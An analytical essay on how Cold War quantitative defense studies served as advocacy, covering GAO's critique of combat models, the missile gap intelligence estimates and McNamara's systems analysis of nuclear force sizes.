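# Quantitative defense models as advocacy, and what their history implies for AI advice

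## When does a defense study become advocacy?

A defense study is an analysis, usually quantitative, that a government office commissions to help it choose forces, weapons or strategy. The United States relied heavily on such studies during the Cold War. Intelligence agencies projected Soviet forces years ahead, Pentagon analysts compared weapons by cost and effectiveness, and computer models simulated tank battles in Germany and nuclear missile exchanges. Some of this work helped officials decide, but some served officials who had already decided and needed numbers to persuade a rival service, the Secretary of Defense or Congress. Someone who reads only the finished study often cannot tell which purpose it served.

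### From a threat to a budget

Most defense studies begin when an office or command needs help with a decision, according to Pentagon testimony quoted in *Models, Data, And War* (1980), a critique by the General Accounting Office, the auditing agency of Congress. The Defense Department spent about a quarter of a billion dollars a year on studies, in many small sums. The Army, Navy and Air Force each wanted studies that supported the forces they proposed. The Secretary of Defense had a staff of analysts to compare those proposals, and Congress had to judge the studies submitted with funding requests.

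Commissions start in much the same way today. According to CNA's *What Would You Say You Do Here?* (2026), a primer from a research center that advises the US Navy, sponsors rarely bring a well-defined problem but frequently bring a list of the options they want studied. That list matters, because a study cannot recommend an option it leaves out. (CNA's in-house language model helped draft this part of the primer, and the human author reviewed and edited it.)

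Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, tied the studies to the budget through a planning, programming and budgeting system. Planners assess the threat, choose a strategy to meet it and work out what forces the strategy requires. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior military advisers, look for the cheapest way to reach a required capability, with no ceiling on the total. The Secretary then sets spending limits for the next five years, and each service proposes the most capability it can get for a fixed sum. The Secretary's analysts write papers on the disputed items, the Secretary decides, and the first year of the approved program becomes the budget request. The system is still in use, with "execution" added to its name, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes it as the department's annual process for allocating resources.

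Different kinds of analysis inform different steps in this chain. A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), for example, helps define the threat. It is the US intelligence agencies' joint judgment on a question, such as how many missiles the Soviet Union would have in five years, and an agency that disagrees may record its dissent.

Systems analysis compares alternative forces or weapons by cost and effectiveness, and its recommendation can depend on the criterion for choosing between them, even when the data stay the same. GAO illustrated the method with a choice between a 90 mm and a 120 mm tank gun. The measure of effectiveness is the range at which each gun has a 90 percent chance of killing an enemy tank with its first shot. The 90 mm gun reaches a modest range at about a third of the 120 mm gun's cost. It wins if the spending limit is low enough, but the 120 mm gun wins if the required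 range is one that only it can reach. If the criterion is the highest ratio of effectiveness to cost, the 90 mm gun wins again, even where its range is too short to be useful.

A nuclear force-exchange model starts with each side's missiles and warheads. It calculates what a first strike would destroy and what each side would have left after the attacked side retaliated with its surviving weapons. James Hodges of the RAND Corporation, a research organization with long ties to the Air Force, recorded a colleague's view that such models are essentially bean-counting. In *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (1991), Hodges replied that only the inputs are counts, and that getting from them to an outcome requires assertions about nuclear combat that mostly have no empirical support.

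### Squishy problems

That objection applies well beyond nuclear war. GAO based its critique on a distinction between rigorously quantifiable problems and "squishy" ones, a term it took from Ralph Strauch of RAND. A squishy problem has no agreed mathematical form, so any model of it depends on the judgment of the person who builds it.

The range of an artillery shell can be quantified rigorously. Without air resistance, a shell fired at 45 degrees travels a distance in feet equal to the square of its muzzle velocity in feet per second divided by 32.2, the acceleration of gravity in feet per second squared. A shell that leaves the barrel at 412.3 feet per second lands about 5,280 feet, or one mile, away. Gunners then correct for wind, air density and the shape of the shell. Anyone can check the result by working through the algebra and test-firing the gun.

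Before a computer can model what conventional forces NATO needs, somebody has to decide what counts as winning (few casualties, ground held, or control of particular objectives), over what period, and whether France will fight. The model GAO examined also needed "breakpoints", the percentage of casualties at which a unit stops attacking or withdraws. GAO warned that a marginal change in one breakpoint could drastically change the policy conclusions drawn from the model, and the theory behind breakpoints conflicted with the records of how real battles ended. Rain that slows an attacker gives the defender time to bring up more troops, but the model left out weather on the ground that rain falls on both armies.

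A critic can still check such a model's arithmetic, but nobody can check whether it matches a war that has not happened. Two analysts with the same knowledge can build plausible models that lead to opposite conclusions, and no experiment will decide between them. Anger (1981) explained in *What Good Are Warfare Models?*, a short paper for the Center for Naval Analyses, that analysts have no enemy to test against in peacetime and do not control what the enemy does in wartime. Fitting the model to an old battle does not help much, since many different models can fit the same battle.

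Anger also calculated how much ordinary errors in a model's inputs can distort a comparison. Suppose a model multiplies the probabilities that a weapon survives, detects its opponent, fires, hits and kills. If each of the five is 25 percent too high, the product is too high by a factor of 1.25 to the fifth power, or about three. Anger thought analysts would be lucky to get errors as small as 25 percent, and advised against reading much into differences smaller than threefold. That is a little harsh on the models, because independent errors would partly cancel. But a model builder who prefers one result can make all the errors run in the same direction, and each choice would look reasonable on its own.

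The models still have some value, and GAO thought so too. *Squishy Problems and Quantitative Methods* (Strauch, 1974) distinguished using a model as a surrogate for the real problem from using it as a perspective on the problem, the way a drawing shows a building from one side. GAO defended something close to the second use, in which the model makes assumptions explicit so that a decisionmaker can probe and change them.

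### GAO's four rungs

In the late 1970s, the Secretary of Defense's analysts, the Joint Chiefs' staff, the Army and the Air Force each used a different model to estimate the forces needed for a war in Europe. GAO used the term "framework" for the models, data and assumptions in a study, and ranked the possible arrangements in four levels of "decision support".

| Rung, from the top | How the participants work |
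|---|---|
| Analytic optimum | They share one framework and combine their judgments in it |
| Analytic comparison | They share one framework but apply their own judgments, so differences are easy to trace |
| Informed debate | They use different frameworks, and each knows the others' |
| Advocacy | They use different frameworks without knowing the others' |

GAO labeled the advocacy rung the status quo and placed most of the analyses behind force planning and disputes between the services on the two lower rungs. One example was a study of how many tanks the United States should hold in reserve for a war. A single analyst in the Secretary's office ran an undocumented model from beginning to end, and the result went to senior officials as a decision paper. The Joint Chiefs and the Army used other models.

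"Advocacy" here describes an arrangement, not a motive, and every analyst involved may be scrupulous. An official who receives three studies built on three unexplained frameworks cannot tell whether they differ in their facts, judgments or methods, and has little to go on except which office to trust.

The Defense Department told GAO in September 1979 that the critique misunderstood how decisions are made. It wrote that senior officials see studies but seldom see models, and that each study's director decides how far to trust the model's results. It added that many questions have no standard method, so the responsible office should be free to choose one, and that a departmental directive already required every study to document its assumptions and data.

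GAO agreed that senior officials see studies rather than models. It had itself written that no single model or analysis drives a decision, and that groups of studies gradually build a consensus. It was less confident that anyone enforced the directive, and cited the tank study. The department had also objected to a recommendation that Congress learn who was behind a study when the assumptions were not open, saying that an analysis should be judged on its merits, whatever the reputation of its sponsors. GAO replied that if, as the department described, a study director's private confidence determines how much of a model gets into the report, readers can't see everything they need to judge those merits. GAO had the better argument, because a study director's preference can shape the report without leaving a record, and the senior official sees a number without the argument about it.

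The department's case for variety is harder to dismiss, because the ladder measures whether disagreements are visible, and an error that everyone shares produces no disagreement. GAO's report includes an example from Alain Enthoven, who headed systems analysis under McNamara. In the 1950s many people in the West believed that the Soviet army had 160 to 175 divisions, and assumed that each was roughly as effective as a NATO division. That gave the Soviets an advantage of nearly ten to one and made a non-nuclear defense of Europe seem hopeless. Enthoven says this helps explain why Washington fell back on the threat of early nuclear attack. The real balance turned out to be very different, but a single framework that treated the divisions as equal would still have been on the top rung of GAO's ladder.

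The division count served as a worst-case estimate of what an adversary could do, not a forecast of what it would probably do. Planners have good reason to want such estimates, since being unprepared can do more harm than overspending. The trouble starts when later documents repeat a figure without saying it is a worst case, and budget planners then treat it as a forecast.

Ten years after GAO's report, Davis and Blumenthal made the same general complaint in *The Base of Sand Problem*, a RAND paper written for the Defense Department. They judged the department's way of developing and using combat models "fatally flawed".

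### Error, bias, advocacy and laundering

A wrong or convenient study can come about in several ways, and accusations of bias often run them together.

The simplest reason a study might favor its sponsor is honest error. In the mid-1970s the Federal Energy Administration modeled the President's plan to lift price controls on energy. Its analysts overlooked that their baseline, the case without the plan, already assumed the controls were gone, so they understated the effects on unemployment and national output by a factor of three to four. A congressional specialist found the mistake during the debate. The error made the President's plan look better, but GAO still presented it as an oversight, which seems right on the evidence. An error that helps the sponsor is a reason to investigate further, but the benefit alone does not show that the error was deliberate.

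Institutional bias doesn't require dishonesty either, because an office's mission, habits and incentives bias its work even when everyone in it is sincere. Hodges observed that clients want information they can trust, while analysts also want to sell the current study, win the next contract and sometimes use a favorite method. The tools can be biased too. The combat model GAO examined represented maneuver poorly, so it tended to favor weapons with more firepower over weapons that move well, regardless of what the person running it wanted.

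Open advocacy is legitimate. When a general brings charts to Congress to ask for a new tank, everyone in the room knows the general is making a case. Hodges defined a "bad model" as one that data contradict or that lacks adequate data, and counted helping to sell an idea among its proper uses, as long as the model only illustrates the idea. The audience then has to judge the argument, because the model adds no evidence.

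Analysis laundering removes that warning by passing a prior preference or a guess through a study so that it comes back looking like an independent finding. Someone usually knows when a preference is laundered, but a guess can be laundered without anyone intending it. *Models, Data, and War* (Stockfisch, 1975), a RAND report whose title GAO later reused, found that one organization's unverified model results could become another organization's facts, and then the inputs to its model. The tables of army advance rates that several combat models shared had a history of this kind. Stockfisch blamed the structure of large bureaucracies more than the people in them. A laboratory measures something for its own purpose, and the figure then moves up and across the hierarchy without its caveats.

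### Evidence that the conclusion came first

Anger remarked that "analysis done with a conclusion in mind is bound to seem conclusive". If so, readers can infer little from a study's polish about how it was produced, and with squishy problems they can't check whether the answer was correct either. They have to rely on evidence about the order of events and about what someone selected. This evidence bears on how the study came about, but a conclusion that came first may still be right.

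The best evidence that a study was advocacy is a document showing that the decision was made before the study began, such as minutes, a memorandum or a dated budget line. But that decision may rest on an earlier, honest study. Evidence that a study influenced a decision is also hard to find. F. B. Kapper, a former scientific adviser to the Joint Chiefs' organization whose remarks GAO reprinted, said it was very difficult to show that a particular study had led to a particular policy.

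A changing rationale for the same purchase is weaker evidence of advocacy, because weapons have several uses and threats change. The evidence is stronger when the quantity also stays the same. If a calculation for one mission yields 200 missiles, and a later calculation for a quite different mission also yields 200, the number probably did not come from either calculation.

Officials can also choose a panel for its views. The choice shows what the organizers wanted to hear, but they may have wanted a neglected position argued properly. Competitive analysis gives a second team the same evidence and compares its conclusions with the first team's. The organizers may deliberately recruit dissenters for the second team, as the CIA did with Team B in 1976. It matters whether they disclosed the choice, and whether anyone with the opposite view had the same access and time.

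The hardest thing to prove is that an analyst picked assumptions for their result. A critic who reruns a model and finds that the conclusion depends on one breakpoint has shown that the conclusion is fragile, but the analyst may have chosen that breakpoint in good faith. To prove specification search, the practice of trying many assumptions and reporting only those that give the wanted answer, the critic needs the runs that the analyst threw away. Without them, the critic can still ask Stockfisch's questions about each important number: Is it a measurement or the output of a model? If a model produced it, has anyone tested the model independently? Who filtered the data as they moved up the hierarchy? If the number is somebody's judgment, whose is it, and who did that person work for?

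## Was the missile gap an error or a budget argument?

The missile gap was the belief, common in the United States between 1957 and 1961, that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) much faster than the United States. The Soviets announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. American intelligence agencies then warned that the Soviets could have hundreds of ICBMs within a few years. In mid-1961 the Soviets had four ICBM launchers, and the United States was already ahead.

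Bird and Bird, both retired CIA analysts, call the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous" in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, their collection of declassified records published by the CIA. The volume also reprints an internal CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, and a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, who puts much more weight on the armed services' competition for money.

### The forecasts and the count

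Two months after Sputnik, the CIA (1957) issued a special estimate on the Soviet ICBM. The CIA's summary, *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, reports that the agencies had just moved the likely date of the first usable missiles from 1960–61 to between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought the Soviets could have 100 missiles about a year after that date and 500 two or three years after it. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* reproduces the 1958 estimate, in which the agencies moved the dates later but kept the same missile numbers.

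In February 1960, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* estimated for the first time how many missiles the Soviets would probably have on launchers, rather than how many they could have. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* cut the figures in June 1961, and an estimate that appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* cut them again that September. The later counts come from Parkinson and Potter.

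| Estimate | Forecast | Later count of launchers |
|---|---|---|
| SNIE 11-10-57, December 1957 | 100 missiles between mid-1959 and mid-1960; 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | 4 in mid-1960; 38 in mid-1962 |
| NIE 11-5-58, 1958 | 100 missiles in 1960; 500 in 1961 or 1962 | 4 in mid-1960; 4 in mid-1961; 38 in mid-1962 |
| NIE 11-8-59, February 1960 | On launchers: 35 in mid-1960; 140–200 in mid-1961; 350–450 in mid-1963 | 4 in mid-1960; 4 in mid-1961; 91 in mid-1963 |
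| NIE 11-8-61, June 1961 | 50–100 launchers in mid-1961, with dissents from "a few" to at least 120 | 4 |
| NIE 11-8/1-61, September 1961 | 10–25 launchers at the time | About 4 |

In a footnote to the 1958 estimate, the agencies explained that they had "selected arbitrarily" the figures of 100 and 500 missiles to give some measure of what Soviet industry could do. The figures did not represent probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles, and the agencies had no direct evidence that the Soviets were preparing to produce or deploy the missile. But a reader who skipped the footnote would have expected 500 Soviet missiles by 1962.

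### Where the 500 came from

Kaplan traces the number to an earlier scare about bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 of the new Bison bombers, and Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many. The analysts then projected future output from the floor space of the Bison factory, two labor shifts, a "learning curve" (the rate at which output rises with experience) and a second factory that nobody had seen. They arrived at about 500 long-range bombers by the early 1960s. American targeting studies had already found that the Soviets would need about 500 to achieve the goals the analysts attributed to them.

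CIA economists under Edward Proctor checked the Air Force's estimate of Bison production against the tail numbers in photographs of the planes. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was apparently building in batches of five rather than the ten the Air Force had assumed, so it was making about half as many bombers as estimated. By mid-1959, the CIA put total Bison production at about 115.

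After Sputnik, the agencies dropped their forecast of a large Soviet bomber force. In Kaplan's account, Air Force intelligence essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500, so the number probably did not come from evidence about missiles. Reusing the number is weaker evidence of a budget motive, because the CIA's analysts also accepted the forecast of 500 missiles, and the CIA had no missiles of its own to fund. Kaplan thinks these analysts shared the Air Force's belief that the Soviets wanted a large force for attacking the United States, and Sputnik allowed them to keep that belief.

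### One assumed factory or two

By February 1960 the estimators had a more elaborate method, but they still had no launchers to count outside the test range. They started from a possible Soviet goal and asked how many missiles Soviet planners would need to be very confident of severely damaging the bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles.

The CIA and the other agencies did not know how accurate or reliable the Soviet missile was, so they calculated how many the Soviets would need under two sets of assumptions. As of January 1960, half of the "best" missiles would land within three nautical miles of the target, and 75 percent would fly properly. For the "worst" missile, the figures were five miles and 55 percent. To destroy SAC's air bases and the unprotected missile sites and command posts in mid-1961, the Soviets would need 225 of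 the best missiles on launchers or 470 of the worst. To destroy the hardened sites as well, they would need 480 of the best or 1,340 of the worst. The requirement therefore varied sixfold with the assumptions about the missile and its targets, and the list of targets came from American plans. The estimators judged that the Soviets would need a crash program to have 480 launchers by mid-1961. They saw no sign of one and settled on a smaller Soviet goal, for which they gave no number.

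The estimators got their range of 140 to 200 missiles by assuming either one large Soviet assembly plant or two. One plant would eventually produce 15 missiles a month, while construction crews would eventually complete nine launchers a month. On that schedule, the Soviets would have 35 missiles on launchers in mid-1960. Another year at nine launchers a month would add 108, for a total of about 140. A second plant, with enough crews to keep up with it, raised the total to 200. The estimators made no allowance for serious breakdowns or bottlenecks, although they acknowledged that such delays are usual.

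American intelligence analysts had much better evidence on flight tests, which American sensors could follow from outside the Soviet Union. In August 1959 a panel of missile experts advising the CIA noticed that the Soviets had made only 15 ICBM tests since the previous November; the panel had expected 20 to 30. It concluded that the program was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, but still expected the Soviets to deploy the missile in large numbers.

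This turned out to be the main mistake. The missile, which Western analysts called the SS-6, weighed about 500,000 pounds and needed enormous amounts of support equipment, and crews could not keep it fueled for long. In a 1968 review in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), Howard Stoertz reported that American intelligence eventually concluded the Soviets had decided in 1958 to deploy only a small number and continue developing better missiles. Analysts could not have discovered that decision by calculating factory output more carefully.

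### The dissents and the weapons

The agencies recorded their disagreements, so readers can compare each agency's forecast with the forces it wanted. The February 1960 figures below include details from an advance copy of the conclusions in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. Most of the August figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). All the forecasts are for mid-1961, when the Soviets had four launchers.

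| Agency | Forecast in February 1960 | Forecast in August 1960 | Forecast in June 1961 | What it wanted to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 185 | 200 | At least 120 | Long-range bombers and thousands of ICBMs |
| Army | About 140 | 50 | "A few" | Non-nuclear ground forces |
| Navy | About 140 | 50 | "A few" | Non-nuclear naval forces and Polaris missile submarines |
| State Department | Toward 200 | 150–200 | 75–125 | No weapons |
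| CIA | 140–200 | 150 | 50–100 | No weapons |

The services' estimates matched their budget interests for heavy bombers as well as for missiles. In February 1960, the joint forecast was that the Soviets would have 120 heavy bombers in mid-1964. The Air Force forecast 200 and the Army forecast 75.

In February, though, the services' forecasts for mid-1961 were only about 45 missiles apart, and even the lowest was about 136 too high, so the error they shared was much larger than their disagreement. (Kaplan places the Army and Navy's forecast of 50 in the February estimate, but their forecast was still higher then.) The Air Force's February dissent was mainly about later years, for which it forecast 640 launchers in mid-1963 and 880 in mid-1964. It argued that Soviet leaders would not be satisfied with deterrence and wanted "decisive military superiority".

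By June 1961 the services' arguments had diverged. The Army and Navy pointed out that the missile was about twice the size of the American Atlas and depended on railways, so the United States would have noticed any substantial construction, yet an intensive search had not found even a probable site. The Air Force argued that Soviet secrecy hid most of the program. It listed about 20 suspected areas beyond those it considered well supported, and added that if some proved mistaken, others would undoubtedly replace them, which meant it could learn nothing from a failed search.

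Budget interests do not explain every position. The State Department's intelligence chief had no weapons to buy, yet forecast more Soviet missiles than the CIA did in June 1961. The Navy's interest was also less simple than the table suggests, because submarines that can survive a surprise attack are easier to justify when the threat to land bases looks severe. The head of naval intelligence had also long doubted Soviet technical ability, and for years refused to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb.

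Kaplan reports that few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the Army and Navy's low estimates of Soviet missiles seriously, partly because the two services' budget motive was so obvious. Those estimates turned out to be the closest to the actual number. The motive was a good reason to check the services' argument, but not to ignore it.

### How the gap became a public issue

In November 1957 the Gaither report, a secret study by a panel of outside advisers, warned President Eisenhower that a Soviet missile attack could destroy SAC's bombers on the ground. Albert Wohlstetter of RAND had made a similar case in a classified report. Air Force leaders eventually accepted the argument but adopted only some of the remedies. They spread bombers over more bases and planned to keep some in the air, which justified more planes and wore them out sooner. They resisted hardened shelters, arguing that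 these might cost $10 billion or more and might not protect the planes from radiation. Kaplan thinks the real reason was that shelters would have weakened the case for the other measures.

RAND's analysts knew that the missile forecasts were uncertain, so they did a sensitivity analysis, which tests whether a conclusion still holds when an assumption changes. They had read forecasts of 500 Soviet missiles and thought it cautious to test their conclusions with 150 or 250. But the CIA had stopped sending its estimates to contractors after 1958, and RAND got its figures from the Air Force. Its analysts did not know that other agencies had forecast as few as 50. The method was sound, but it could not make up for the narrow range of inputs that RAND's client supplied.

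Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator, former Secretary of the Air Force and likely presidential candidate, heard a rumor from Thomas Lanphier that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Lanphier was a former aide who now worked for Convair, the company that made the Atlas missile. In August 1958 they took the rumor to Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, whose staff had counted six ICBM tests. An interagency committee investigated and found nothing to support a higher count. It suspected that Lanphier's sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles. Lanphier objected that six tests could not be right, because Convair needed at least 20 before it could call a missile reliable and the Soviets were forecast to have 100 missiles in 1959 or 1960. His argument was good, but the error was in the forecast of 100 missiles.

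The administration's reassurances did not help much. In January 1960 the Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson called Dulles to a hearing to ask why "the yardstick" had changed. The suspicion was understandable, since the new method suited the administration. It was also the better method for this purpose, but its estimates were still far too high.

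The columnist Joseph Alsop promoted the gap in the press, and John Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign, blaming Eisenhower for letting it develop. The National Security Agency's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a memoir by one of its analysts, defends Kennedy as merely reflecting the intelligence estimates of the time. The estimates partly support that defense. The 1957 schedule called for 65 American Atlas missiles in 1961, so the CIA's August 1960 forecast of 150 Soviet missiles implied a gap. However, the Army and Navy forecast 50, which implied no gap, and the August estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes. The administration briefed Kennedy as the Democratic nominee, but it is unclear how much of that disagreement the briefers passed on.

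### The search for launchers

After the Senate hearing, Dulles ordered a new look at the evidence. An interagency group from the Army, Navy, Air Force, CIA and NSA began meeting in February 1960. The Air Force had not shared its long list of suspected launch sites. Colonel Earl McFarland, the Air Force officer who chaired the parent committee, had to obtain it through what Parkinson and Potter call, in effect, a summons to his own service.

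The group, which reported in April, had apparently examined about 95 locations. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. It rated none of the others as probable, four as possible and 12 as undetermined, and considered the rest doubtful or ruled them out. The NSA analyst, who joined the group's permanent successor, says it found that Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site. That contradicted the estimate the agencies had approved two months earlier, which put 35 missiles on launchers that summer.

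Proctor and a colleague, Roland Inlow, had another reason for doubt. From American experience, they calculated that a force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and nobody had seen anything on that scale. Yet the CIA barely changed its forecast for mid-1961. In the August 1960 estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the agencies describe an "extensive re-examination" of the evidence, but the CIA still favored a program that would reach 150 launchers the following summer. Its analysts reasoned that U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. The flights there had ended after the Soviets shot one down on May 1, so the planes could not photograph the rest.

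The caution had some basis, because Plesetsk, one of the four "possible" sites, was an SS-6 base. An estimate of zero would also have been wrong, but by four launchers rather than more than a hundred.

Satellites settled the question. In August 1960 the first successful mission of Corona, the CIA's secret photographic satellite, returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The resolution was low at first, but over the next year interpreters could see that many suspected sites were not missile sites, or that construction had barely begun. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the gap was a bluff by the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. That summer, in a memorandum that the State Department later printed, intelligence officials called their own June figure of 50 to 100 launchers "probably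 too high". In September they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, and Alsop told newspaper readers of the change four days later. The Air Force still dissented, predicting that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 as a stopgap.

### How reasonable were the estimates?

For 1957 and 1958, the CIA's verdict seems about right. The Soviets had tested a working ICBM, Khrushchev was boasting about it, and American intelligence could see very little of Soviet territory. The estimate of August 1960 is harder to defend. By then the search had confirmed only the test range, and the agencies' analysts had worked out how conspicuous a large program would be. They had good reason to allow for missiles they had missed, but no good reason to exclude a very small force from the CIA's preferred forecast.

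Some of the estimators knew how little evidence they had. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that produced the estimates, drafted a note for Dulles to use in briefings. Kent called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal", and wrote that the estimators would rather give no numbers but that the threat was too important for them to refuse. The draft went unpublished, and Stoertz had only recently found it when he reviewed the episode in 1968. Stoertz conceded that the estimates were far too high, and blamed poor evidence and the pressure of defense planning. He had worked on the estimates staff, so he was partly judging his own office's work.

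Decent evidence supports the charge that the Air Force inflated its estimates to serve its budget. Bird and Bird themselves write that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit. Kaplan describes Air Force intelligence officers as under constant pressure to keep their estimates consistent with the service's budget. He also reports that George Keegan, an intelligence officer at SAC, had trained in a group whose job was to imagine horrifying things the Soviets might be doing and then look for evidence. Keegan claimed in briefings that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. This evidence shows an incentive and a habit of mind, but it does not show that anyone inflated a figure they believed was correct. Officers who thought the Soviets wanted superiority would have expected a large force anyway.

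Most of the early overestimate looks like an honest error shared by agencies with and without budgets at stake. Budget interests better explain why, as evidence came in, the Army and Navy quickly gave up the large numbers and the Air Force would not. The public campaign was advocacy, and it depended on people outside the intelligence agencies not knowing how weak the evidence was.

### What the correction did to missile procurement

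After Sputnik, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once, and it made most of the spending decisions before anyone had a reliable count of Soviet launchers. Bird and Bird write that the September 1961 estimate gave officials a new basis for planning procurement in 1962 and 1963. It did not lead them to shrink the American force to match the Soviet one, and the United States went on to build about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, the solid-fuel successor to the Atlas.

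The correction may have made it easier to reject larger requests. Gresham, in a popular history, links SAC's commander to a figure of 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times the number built. But the passage is garbled and describes the 10,000 as a Soviet force, so it is poor evidence of what SAC requested.

If the gap had been the main reason for the American buildup, its disappearance should have led to large cuts. There were no such cuts, which suggests that the gap was partly a pretext, but there are other explanations. Officials also wanted missiles that could survive a first strike, and they correctly expected the Soviets to deploy better ICBMs soon. The forecast of February 1960 had been 350 to 450 launchers by the summer of 1963. An estimate that the State Department later printed put the Soviet force at 105 to 120 operational launchers in October 1963, with about 220 in all at various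 stages of construction. Later in the 1960s the agencies made the opposite mistake and forecast too few, as the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* acknowledges.

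## Did McNamara's analysts choose forces or defend choices already made?

Robert McNamara's Office of Systems Analysis was a civilian staff that compared the armed services' requests by cost and effectiveness. Many of its members came from RAND, and critics called them the Whiz Kids. In his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, General Kent names Charles Hitch as the head of the office under McNamara. Alain Enthoven, an economist who had done research for the Air Force at RAND, joined the Pentagon in 1961 and ran the office as an assistant secretary from 1965 to 1969.

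Enthoven and Smith gave the analysts' side in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), but both had worked in McNamara's analysis office and were defending their own record. White House papers from the period are a useful check because the President's staff read the same calculations and did not always accept them.

In a mid-1980s American Heritage interview, *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, Enthoven explained why McNamara's analysts were needed. He said that generals who have spent their careers on bombers tend to want more of them, much as surgeons tend to favor surgery. The services also understated costs to get their weapons approved, he said, so the analysts made their own estimates. Their estimate for the B-70, a proposed high-speed bomber, was considerably higher than the Air Force's.

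The analysts had preferences too. Enthoven said their opposition to the B-70 rested mainly on RAND studies that favored weapons able to survive a surprise attack over bombers crowded onto a few bases. They had probably made up their minds about the plane before they reached the Pentagon, though earlier analysis had persuaded them.

### The case against the services' requests

The September 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* compared a recommended nuclear force with the one the services had proposed. The two differed most on the Air Force's Minuteman missile.

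| Planned for mid-1967 | McNamara | Individual services |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman in silos | 900 | 2,300 |
| Mobile Minuteman | 100 | 300 |
| Polaris missiles | 656 | 720 |
| All ICBMs and Polaris missiles | 1,887 | 3,569 |
| Five-year cost of all long-range nuclear forces | $31.3 billion | $41.0 billion |

To compare the two forces, the analysts assumed that the Soviets struck first in a well-planned attack with little warning. They estimated how many American weapons would survive, work properly and get through Soviet defenses, then matched those weapons to a list of Soviet targets. They did this three times, with optimistic, median and pessimistic assumptions. These are some of the results for 1967, as the percentage of each kind of target destroyed:

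| Target | Median: McNamara | Median: services | Pessimistic: McNamara | Pessimistic: services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial floor space in cities | 79 | 79 | 68 | 68 |
| Bomber bases | 94 | 99 | 81 | 99 |
| Unprotected ICBM sites | 82 | 97 | 43 | 97 |
| Nuclear storage and production | 46 | 79 | 0 | 31 |
| Hardened ICBM sites | 7 | 25 | 1 | 5 |

McNamara concluded that the services' larger force ran into "strongly diminishing returns" and was not worth another $10 billion. That was clearly true for cities but much less true for military targets, and McNamara had just told the President that the force should be able to strike military targets while holding weapons in reserve against cities. For that purpose, the larger force did far better if the war went badly.

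Major W. Y. Smith, a military aide in the White House, noticed this within weeks. In *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 2*, he also objected to the service proposals McNamara had chosen for comparison. The services had opened with high bids, as they usually did before a negotiation. On September 11 the Joint Chiefs agreed on a lower request of 300 new silo-based Minuteman missiles in the next budget, compared with the Air Force's 600 and McNamara's 100. McNamara listed the Chiefs' figure but compared costs and effectiveness only with the opening bids. Smith thought this might be a "straw man", intentional or not, and acknowledged that the analysts had probably done most of their work before the Chiefs agreed.

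McNamara sent the services a draft in August, giving them a chance to reply. Curtis LeMay, the Air Force Chief of Staff, attacked its assumptions in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* (LeMay, 1961). He complained that the analysts had averaged two extreme forecasts of Soviet missile numbers and called the result a median, and that they exaggerated how well future Soviet missiles could destroy their targets. Both points were reasonable to raise. But LeMay also reported that the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the sections with the target calculations from the President, on security grounds. If they had succeeded, Kennedy's staff would have seen McNamara's conclusions without the means to challenge them.

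*Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* passed on a White House staff review of McNamara's proposed forces. The reviewers accepted that nothing larger was necessary, but most of them pointed out that McNamara's analysis also suggested a smaller force would do. They asked, for example, why the country needed 41 Polaris submarines threatening 200 cities when the 29 already approved could threaten about 150.

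### How much destruction was enough?

McNamara's eventual answer was "assured destruction", the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still do unacceptable damage to the attacker. The analysts measured this by the share of Soviet people killed and industry destroyed. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* summarizes the figures that Enthoven and Smith published. One hundred one-megaton warheads reaching their targets would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Two hundred would kill 21 percent and destroy 72 percent. The second hundred added only 6 percentage points to the deaths and 13 to the industrial damage, and further warheads added less and less.

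The curve flattens because planners aim at the most valuable targets first. According to McNamara's 1961 memorandum, the 170 largest Soviet cities held about 80 percent of the country's industrial floor space. Once those cities have been hit, more warheads would destroy little additional industry. The population was more spread out, with about 50 million of the country's 210 million people living in those cities, and many of the deaths elsewhere would come from fallout.

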